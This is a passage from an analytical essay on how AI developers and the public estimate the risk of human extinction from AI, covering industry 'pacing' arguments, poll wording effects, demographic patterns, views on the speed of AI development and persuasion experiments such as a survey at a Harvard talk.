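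There is some public evidence of pressure to sound moderate. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned against "doomerism", by which he meant a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk, and criticised earlier voices for language that put people off. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was telling worried people not to speak too plainly. Palisade's interviewees said that AI companies celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes an organisation that exists to help staff who are thinking of speaking out and has surveyed them about the obstacles they face.

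Resignations can also make a company's staff look less worried than they were. If the ten most worried people in a team of a hundred leave, the team's average estimate of the risk falls, even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Why people who fear AI keep building it

A 10% chance of killing everyone would end most engineering projects. Down To Earth gives three reasons why AI companies carry on: they expect enormous benefits, they think nobody can learn to make advanced AI safe without building it, and they believe someone else will build it if they don't.

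Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people train, inspect and, if necessary, hold back their models, and is not fixed like the odds in a throw of dice. Amodei also argues that if several companies can build powerful AI, it is better for at least one of them to be careful and successful, because the others will copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

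This argument depends on how a company changes the risk, which an estimate of the total risk doesn't show. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% with a careful company in the race. If it would be 12% without the company, its staff could say that they lower the risk by two percentage points, even though they work on something that may kill everyone. But if the company's presence makes its rivals hurry, and the risk would be only 8% without it, the same staff are raising the risk by two points.

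Mowshowitz's essay *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic pushes others to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices, and that it could set an example just as well from second place. Every company can also argue that it should stay in the race because it is the most careful, though this can be true of only one of them.

Nanda said that he would leave DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks of AI. A safety researcher can believe that more easily than someone whose work, like Coxon's old job, makes models more capable. Christiano joined OpenAI's board to oversee safety, and wrote that joining did not mean he endorsed the company's practices.

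Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much the race is a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. In his view, their idea of pacing the frontier amounts to "don't speed up a lot".

The usual reply is that a company that stopped alone would hand the lead to a less careful one. This is partly right, because a company that is three months ahead can delay superintelligence by only about three months by stopping. But that doesn't mean it must go as fast as it can. Christiano thinks an acceptable level of risk would require national and international agreements, but he also says developers can do a lot on their own, including slowing down. He told Patel that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

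Anthropic has so far offered far less than the year or two that Amodei wants. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, mocks its 14-day waiting period. He compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei proposes slowing to 85. Häggström optimistically assumes that reaching a critical level would take six more generations of models, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total.

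### Who is missing

The people who spoke out are not a random sample of those who build AI. Palisade acknowledges that it found its interviewees through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. It has released 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. Jeffrey Ladish, the only one of the 12 from Anthropic, is the executive director of Palisade, whose stated mission is to help avoid permanent disempowerment by AI. He said he left Anthropic because AI development needs real government oversight.

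The replies to Coxon have the same problem, since employees who thought he was talking nonsense had little reason to risk arguing with him in front of millions of people. The July letter has far more signatories, but they endorsed a policy rather than a probability estimate.

The ESPAI survey is a better guide to what AI researchers in general believe, although it reaches few people at the leading companies. Nanda's "at least 10%" is close to the median answer in the survey's latest round, while Irving's estimate of roughly even odds is far above it.

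## How likely the public thinks extinction is

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post about two weeks later, 33% saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked people in Britain in 2024 to list three likely causes of extinction, 9% mentioned AI.

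Other results fall almost anywhere between these. In a September poll for Politico, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounds up to two-thirds. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) found that 53% thought it likely, and YouGov (2026) found that 45% were concerned about it. In a poll for the magazine The Argument, 27% of voters thought extinction likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). When YouGov (2025) offered a list of possible causes of extinction, 16% picked AI. When Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans to give the likelihood as a percentage, the median answer was 15%.

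| Poll and dates | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned people are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all concerned |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
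| Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | Whether AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | How concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% very, 27% somewhat, 22% not very, 16% not at all concerned, 18% not sure |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 US adults | How high the risk of human extinction is from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |
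| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| YouGov, 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 US adult citizens | Which of 11 causes are "the most likely to cause human extinction" (up to three) | 16% picked robots or AI |
| Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | The percentage chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 15%, mean 26% |
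| Rethink Priorities, 31 July–2 August 2024 | 1,452 British adults | Three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years", in people's own words | 9% mentioned AI |

Chance differences between samples explain very little of this gap, which is more than 60 percentage points. The American pollsters report margins of error between 2 and 4 points.

### What each wording measures

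People can be concerned about something without thinking it likely, and Quinnipiac's wording makes it especially easy to say yes because it refers only to whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could honestly answer that she is somewhat concerned. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race. Two years later, when people could pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, 2% picked aliens.

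People with no opinion explain part of the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45%. YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer and 18% chose it, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Leaving these people out raises the share who were concerned to 54% in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's, which narrows the gap by about a third. The rest could come from the softer wording or from the roughly six months between the polls, which included the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

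The Politico and ABC polls found similar levels of serious concern, although their results seem to differ by a factor of two. Politico's headline figure of two-thirds includes the 26% who called the risk moderate. Without them, 37% saw a significant risk or thought destruction almost certain, which is close to the 33% who told ABC's pollsters that the risk of extinction was high. In both polls, about a third of Americans saw a serious danger, and in Politico's, most saw at least a moderate one.

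It is harder to explain why 53% of Yahoo/YouGov's respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, when only 27% of The Argument's thought extinction likely. One poll covered all adults and the other only registered voters, but that difference seems too small to halve the result. "Destroy humanity" may be a looser phrase than "go extinct". Someone who expects AI to ruin everything she values about human life could say it will destroy humanity without expecting extinction.

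Questions that ask for the most likely causes of extinction have the same limitation as the University College London survey of researchers, because they compare AI with other dangers. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone may use all three answers on nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic, while someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible might still write "AI" because they have to give an answer. The 9% in Britain therefore doesn't measure how many people believe AI could end humanity, and it doesn't contradict the much higher American figures.

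The share of people who name AI also depends on whether it is on a list of answers. About 17% of British respondents picked it from YouGov's list in 2023, nearly twice as many as thought of it themselves. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 38% picking it from YouGov's list and 58% naming it when they wrote their own answers. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of extinction by AI until someone mentions it, or may worry that they will look silly unless a pollster presents it as a normal answer.

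Polls about extinction outside the United States and Britain are scarce. Rethink Priorities cites surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, in which 11% of Dutch and 7% of American respondents named AI in their own words as a possible cause of extinction. These figures are close to the 9% in Britain, which suggests that the large differences between American polls come more from how the question is asked than from anything unusual about Americans. In Britain too, many more people fear AI in general than name it as a possible cause of extinction. In April 2026, 41% agreed that they were afraid of AI, according to King's College London.

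### Changing the question on purpose

In an initial poll in April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about AI ending the human race. Respondents had already answered questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a proposed pause, and the pause question mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". People complained online that this could push respondents towards worry.

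YouGov then ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens with the questions in a more careful order. It first asked about the chance of humanity ending from any cause, listed AI among nine possible causes, and moved the pause question after the ones about extinction. It also asked whether extinction by AI was likely before asking about concern, and skipped the concern question for the 10% who said extinction by AI was impossible. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned, and in the second, 44% thought extinction by AI at least somewhat likely.

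Naming a cause had a much bigger effect. Only 43% of respondents were concerned about the human race ending at all, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. So at least 23% were worried about nuclear weapons ending the human race but not about the human race ending. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. Here the specific event, a nuclear war, is also easier to picture than "the end of the human race".

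This probably raises the figures for AI as well. Concern about extinction by AI was only three points higher than concern about extinction in general. In another YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly fewer than the 45% who gave that answer about AI in spring 2026. AI is a technology, so the 41% should be at least as high as the 45%, but a gap that small could be chance.

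Asking for a number can greatly change people's answers. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities offered a scale in words and estimated that 66% of Americans thought extinction by AI was "not at all likely". In June it asked for a percentage instead. The median answer was 15%, and only about 13% of people would have answered exactly zero.

Half the population gave a chance of 15% or more, and 66% said "not at all likely". If both questions covered the same period and nobody changed their mind between April and June, at least 16% of people must call an event "not at all likely" while giving it at least a 15% chance. Very few people would say that about a one-in-six chance of their house burning down.

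Some opinions may have changed, because the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction came out a few days before the June survey. Respondents also judged that statement in the survey, and if they read it before giving their estimates, it could have raised them. But Rethink Priorities found almost no change in general worry about AI between the two surveys, so a sudden rise in fear is an unlikely explanation. More likely, many people have no probability in mind and choose one to suit the scale.

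The answers to the June question were also very uneven. The mean was 26% and the median was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. AI researchers' median answer to the 2023 ESPAI survey was only 5%, even though that question included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and so should have produced higher numbers than Rethink Priorities' question. This difference doesn't show that the public is more pessimistic than researchers, because people who had never thought about the subject may have treated 15% as a small number.

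Because wording affects the results so much, the best evidence of change over time comes from pollsters who repeat the same question. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race. That share had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. It rose again between March and the middle of 2025 and reached 45% in spring 2026. Concern had therefore not grown overall in those three years, although a comparison starting in late 2024 would show a sharp increase.

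The autumn polls followed weeks of unusual publicity. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% of Americans had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. The publicity might well have made people more afraid of extinction, but it does not seem to have made them more negative about AI in general. 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

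### Who is more afraid

**Age.** Young Americans are much more concerned than old ones about AI ending humanity. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The gap was about the same for extinction in general (62% against 29%), and young people were more than twice as likely to expect humanity to end within ten years (30% against 13%). Much of the difference therefore has little to do with AI. There was no age gap for nuclear weapons or world war, so young people aren't simply more anxious about everything.

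People can be concerned without wanting the world to act. In Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey, people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the Center for AI Safety's statement, though most still supported it.

More women than men are frightened of AI, but women aren't clearly more likely to expect it to cause extinction. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 27% of women and 19% of men said advances in AI made them feel scared. In 2025, 17% of women and 16% of men chose AI as among the most likely causes of extinction. In Britain, men may have been slightly more likely than women to mention AI as a cause, but the difference could be zero.

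Liberals in the United States have become more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. In ABC's October poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

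Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down Politico's results by vote. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. More Harris voters (26%) than Trump voters (17%) chose the next answer down, "significant".

In YouGov's 2025 list of causes, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick AI, by 18% to 12%, which seems to contradict the findings above. This is probably because respondents could pick only three causes. Climate change was picked by 56% of Democrats but only 12% of Republicans, so more Republicans had a choice left for something else. Rethink Priorities noticed the same pattern in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to mention AI and much less likely to mention climate change.

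People who use AI a lot were more worried about extinction than other people in 2023, but they seem to be less worried now. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In a spring 2026 survey by Chapman University in California, people who used AI a lot were less worried about AI, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. In August 2026, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, close to the 50% of all Americans, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

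Of these surveys, only YouGov's asked about extinction. The people using chatbots in early 2023 were also probably younger than average and had probably read more about AI, and both could have made them more worried. By spring 2026 only 26% of Americans told YouGov that they never used AI tools, so users had become much more like the general public.

Age, sex and politics are weak predictors of how concerned a particular person is about AI. In an analysis by Clearer Thinking, a group that makes tools for better decisions, demographic traits explained only 8% of the variation in concern about AI. The analysis covered 16 possible problems, so the figure for extinction alone could be different.

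### Why belief seldom becomes a priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity go extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, which is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These rates are calculated from rounded figures, so they could be equal. Thinking extinction likely seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats AI as a priority.

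When voters can list only two issues, one who ranks AI third looks the same as one who never thinks about it. But the same gap appears with less restrictive questions. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the same survey, 68% worried only a little or not at all about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives.

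In Politico's poll, 17% of respondents thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. If that holds for the whole country, more than 40 million adults think so, and it is hard to believe that so many people live with that expectation. Giving this answer to a pollster has no consequences for respondents, and they may use it to say that they dislike AI or distrust the companies that make it. About a quarter of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction were doing it as marketing, a finding also noted in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

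The inconsistent answers about nuclear weapons and about percentages support this explanation. But the answers aren't random. YouGov got 46% twice in one month from different questionnaires, and almost the same result three years later. People seem to have a stable feeling that AI could end badly, but this feeling seems much weaker than a belief they would act on.

Most of these polls don't specify a time frame, so someone who expects AI to end humanity in 500 years can truthfully say that extinction is likely. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 51% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years, but only 18% thought so about the next ten. Voters who expect a disaster centuries from now have little reason to rank it above current problems such as medical bills.

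YouGov's 2026 poll gives some support to this. While 45% of people were concerned about AI ending the human race, only 19% expected AI to affect their own lives a lot. At least 26% were therefore concerned about extinction without expecting AI to affect their own lives a lot, so they presumably didn't expect to be among the dead. They may think of extinction as happening after their lifetime, or as a small chance of something terrible.

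With more ordinary dangers, such as job loss, people also worry less about themselves than about people in general. In the same poll, 76% were at least somewhat concerned about AI replacing human jobs, but only 36% of workers were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to it.

Some people may think extinction likely but feel helpless to prevent it, and so see no use in voting about it. In ABC's October poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI, and 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If no candidate seems able to help, it makes more sense to vote on the price of food. But very large majorities in the same polls want stricter safety rules, which suggests that most people think something could be done. A direct test would take people who think extinction likely and compare those who believe governments can prevent it with those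 who believe nobody can.

**A limited capacity for worry.** The polls show little sign that people have what some psychologists call a "finite pool of worry", in which concern about one danger leaves less for others. In 2023, 10% of Americans told YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction, including aliens and an asteroid. Majorities in ABC's poll saw a high risk of hacking, lost jobs, growing inequality and people becoming unable to make decisions without AI. People seem able to keep adding worries when each question is separate. But they can have no more than two top issues and only one vote, so the limit seems to be on attention and action more than on worry.

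**More common fears about AI.** Even among AI risks, extinction is far from the most common fear. In ABC's poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% of it eliminating many jobs, compared with 33% for extinction. In spring 2026, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 18% about the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%).

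These other worries have climbed in Chapman University's yearly ranking of American fears, and in the 2026 edition AI entered the top ten for the first time. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year, followed by another world war and then AI harming the political process. AI hurting the economy came seventh. AI harming the environment, replacing people at work and damaging personal relationships were all in the top 25.

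This is a good explanation of why people who think about AI don't think mainly about extinction, but it doesn't explain The Argument's result. The 6% includes everyone who put AI in their top two, whether they were afraid of extinction, deepfakes or unemployment. Some voters may have put their fear of losing work under "the economy" instead, but few saw AI itself as a top issue. That result came only a few months after Chapman found two AI fears in the top ten, so even strong fear of AI doesn't reliably become a political priority.

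**How bad extinction seems.** People may also give less weight to the survival of humanity than philosophers expect. For *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States to compare three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank these from best to worst in that order, so the important question was which difference is bigger. People who think mainly of the victims will choose the difference between no catastrophe and 80%, because it contains four-fifths of the deaths, while people who think of future generations will choose the difference between 80% and everyone, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants.

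Only about a quarter thought the step from 80% dying to everyone dying was the bigger one. More people chose that step when the researchers asked about zebras instead of humans, described a catastrophe that sterilised people instead of killing them, or told participants to think about long-term consequences. When participants learned that humanity would otherwise have a wonderful future, about three-quarters chose that step. So most people can see extinction as uniquely bad, but usually only when something draws their attention to the future that would be lost.

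That helps explain why extinction doesn't stand out among other disasters. It can't fully explain why voters rank extinction below everyday problems, because a disaster that killed 80% of humanity would still be far worse than high rents. The participants also thought extinction should be prevented.

I think the best explanations are that people expect extinction to be far off and that answering a poll commits them to nothing, and both can apply at once. Someone with only a vague feeling that AI will end badly one day can express it in a poll without having any reason to change her vote. People can also think extinction is likely without being concerned about it. In 2023, 62% of Americans told YouGov that an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it.

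Jain thinks AI will stay a theoretical danger for most voters until it affects them, and opinion could then move quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how much overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States, would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so in 2022. His own poll has a hint of the same effect, because voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI and machines have already changed the work the most.

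The poll ended in early June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation. If Jain is right that events matter more than arguments, asking the same question again should show whether these two were enough to change the result. Both got enormous publicity but did no visible harm to most voters, so the figure for AI could still be close to 6%.

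## Views of the pace, and what changes them

About two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too quickly, and they already thought so before the warnings of September 2026. The latest figure comes from a survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between The Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In that survey, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), and 27% said the pace was about right (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

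The poll came less than three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, but the warnings may not explain the result, because majorities had already given the same answer in January and February. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February, and RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January Fox News poll that found 59%. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May with a similar question, and 63% in late July.

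| Poll, 2026 | Too quickly | About right | Too slowly | No opinion | "Too quickly" among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, 25–27 July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The last column shows why comparing different pollsters is risky. It leaves out people with no opinion, and the share who think AI is moving too quickly is ten points lower in September than in February, more likely because the polls differed than because views changed. Pew let people say they weren't sure, while nearly all of AP-NORC's respondents gave an opinion, and many undecided people probably chose "about right". Neither the steady figures in the first column nor the falling ones in the last are good evidence of a trend.

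The parties may also be moving apart, even though the total has held steady. In a YouGov poll around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In late July the figures were 68% and 56%, and in AP-NORC's poll they were 76% and 54%. Some of the change could be due to chance or wording, since each party's share of a sample is fairly small and AP-NORC is a different pollster. But Republicans seem to have become less concerned about the pace before September, when President Trump's opposition to slowing AI became a big story.

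The evidence on age is mixed. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people aged 60 or over. In YouGov's poll around the start of June, 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of those 45 and over. People in their thirties and early forties may be the most relaxed, which would fit both results, or young people may have changed their minds over the summer.

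### Expecting less progress but finding it too fast

The public expects AI to improve more slowly than experts do. In April and May 2026, participants in LEAP, the repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, forecast when AI would complete software tasks that would take a human expert at least eight hours. The median member of the public saw even odds that AI would complete such tasks 80% of the time by 2037, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2028 for the median superforecaster (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

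The groups hardly differed about the near future. When the survey began, AI could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with that reliability. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. So the public expected the task length to double in about eight months, then take roughly ten years to rise from three hours to eight, which is less than one and a half further doublings. Experts also expected progress to slow, but much less sharply. The median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but it seems likely that many members of the public gave a sensible number for December and, for the harder task, a date that just meant "a long way off". On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above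 the public's forecast for the end of the year.

The public also revised its expectations less than experts and superforecasters did. The institute measured how much a technology changes society on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and spring 2026, experts who took part both times raised their average forecast for AI's effect by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25.

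People who expect less from AI want it to go slower. These views are compatible because "too fast" compares a speed with a limit, and people choose the limit themselves. A mother who thinks a van is passing her child's school at 35 miles an hour can be angrier than a delivery driver who thinks it's doing 45, because her limit for that street is much lower.

People who expect AI to do mostly harm have reason to want it to slow down, even if they don't believe superintelligence is close. Only 42% of LEAP's public respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. While 58.3% of experts thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, only 36.9% of the public agreed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on two surveys by a research centre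 at the University of Pennsylvania, found that 69% of the public expected AI to harm privacy over the next ten years, 61% children's safety online and 58% jobs. Medical research was the main exception, with 57% expecting AI to help.

People may also be judging what AI already does, or is about to do, in their own line of work. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in AP-NORC's poll, told The Associated Press that his biggest worry was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks on the motorway all day and night, which wouldn't require AI that outperforms humans at every task. Others may feel that the government can't keep up. In the Fox News poll, only 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down slightly from 39% in 2023.

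In a third comparison, a slight majority told the Quinnipiac University Poll in March that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Someone who had expected almost no progress could say this and still think the eight-hour tasks are a decade away. A politician would therefore be wrong to read the 64% as a sign that most voters expect human-level AI soon.

### The same people asked twice

Most polls use a new sample each time, so a figure can change because people have changed their minds or because different people answered. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. Annenberg's surveys are useful here because 1,241 adults answered both, the first in February and March 2026 and the second between 16 June and 19 July. The surveys covered AI's likely effects, regulation and the data centres that house the computers AI runs on, but had no question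 about the pace of AI.

| View | February–March | June–July | Change between full samples, in points | Average change in the same people, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 | +3.4 |
| Opposes new data centres in own area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 | +12.5 |

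The first two changes are small enough to be chance. The third is far too large for that, and it appears when the same people are asked again, so a change in who took part can't explain it. In four months, local data centres gained opponents equal to about one in eight adults, while the general view of AI stayed where it was. People can evidently change their minds quickly about something that might be built near them.

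Individual answers changed even though the average stayed steady. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some respondents must have become more hopeful and others less so. Part of this change is probably carelessness, since a person with no firm view may tick "somewhat negative" in March and the middle option in July without having thought about AI in between.

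In the same surveys, a change in a group's members can look like a change of mind. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, the share expecting a negative effect on the country rose from 46% to 54%, while among heavy users it fell from 34% to 29%. But people also moved between the groups, since the share who had not used AI rose from 16% to 21% and the share of heavy users fell. If some people who already disliked AI stopped using it, non-users would look more negative and the remaining users less negative, even if nobody's opinion of AI had changed.

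### An evening at Harvard

Surveying people before and after a single event can show whether their views changed. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

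About 180 people came to the talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 129 of them answered a survey beforehand and 113 answered it afterwards, but the analysis uses only the 89 who could be matched across both. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the least impressed listeners had left early, comparing everyone who answered before with everyone who answered after would have shown a rise even if the talk had persuaded nobody.

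The mean answer to the survey's version of ESPAI's question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median could only move by a whole range.

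| How much people had heard of the subject before | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' estimates moved most and those of self-described experts did not rise, although "20% of experts" is only two people. The groups started with similar estimates, so the difference appeared during the evening. This fits the 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which well-informed sceptics argued for weeks and barely changed their estimates. People who have already heard the main arguments learn little from hearing them again.

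However, the survey asked people about their earlier familiarity only after the event. A listener surprised by the arguments might decide she had known only "a little" before, while one who heard nothing new might rate herself an expert. The pattern would then partly reflect how people felt about the talk.

The study also had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions twice without hearing the talk, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. If another 89 people had gone to a lecture on black holes, and their mean estimate of AI risk had risen by two points because they had an hour to think about the first survey, only about four of the six points at Harvard would be due to the event. Social pressure may also have raised the estimates, as the paper acknowledges, because people had just listened to a speaker who clearly hoped for high answers. The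 survey was anonymous, which should reduce that pressure a little.

Participants also became more confident in their estimates, which Kestin and Soares interpret in their paper as a sign of genuine changes in belief. This is weak evidence, because an hour with a persuasive and very certain speaker could raise people's confidence even if his arguments were bad. The speaker also co-wrote the paper, so he was helping to measure his own effect.

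Even a perfect measurement would apply only to people like these, who chose to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title and whose mean estimate at the start was far above that of AI researchers. Nobody asked them again later, so the study can't show whether the change lasted.

### Forecast dates and extinction warnings

Randomised experiments solve the control-group problem. If chance alone decides who reads what, a later difference between large groups must come mostly from what they read.

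In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people become more anxious when told that transformative AI will arrive sooner. They told different groups of Americans that experts expected such AI, which could do the work of people in many professions, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. The forecasts made people slightly more worried about losing their jobs, but nearer dates didn't alarm them more than later ones. Support for policies such as retraining and a basic income hardly changed.

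This result is surprising if people reason as planners do. A 45-year-old worker who believed AI would be able to do her job in two years should be much more worried than one who expected it after she had retired. People may not have believed the early date, or their views of their own jobs may already have been too settled for one short text to change. Similarly, months of AI news barely changed the forecasts of LEAP's public respondents.

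Others worry that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about present harms such as misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

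That is more direct evidence against a "finite pool of worry" than the polls provided. But newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited time, so they could still give extinction attention that would otherwise go to discrimination in hiring, even if every reader can worry about both.

The effect of a warning may also depend on who gives it and who hears it. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) told people that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. People often call an argument convincing when they already agree with it, so these ratings may not mean that the message changed anyone's mind.

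### Before and after the summer of 2026

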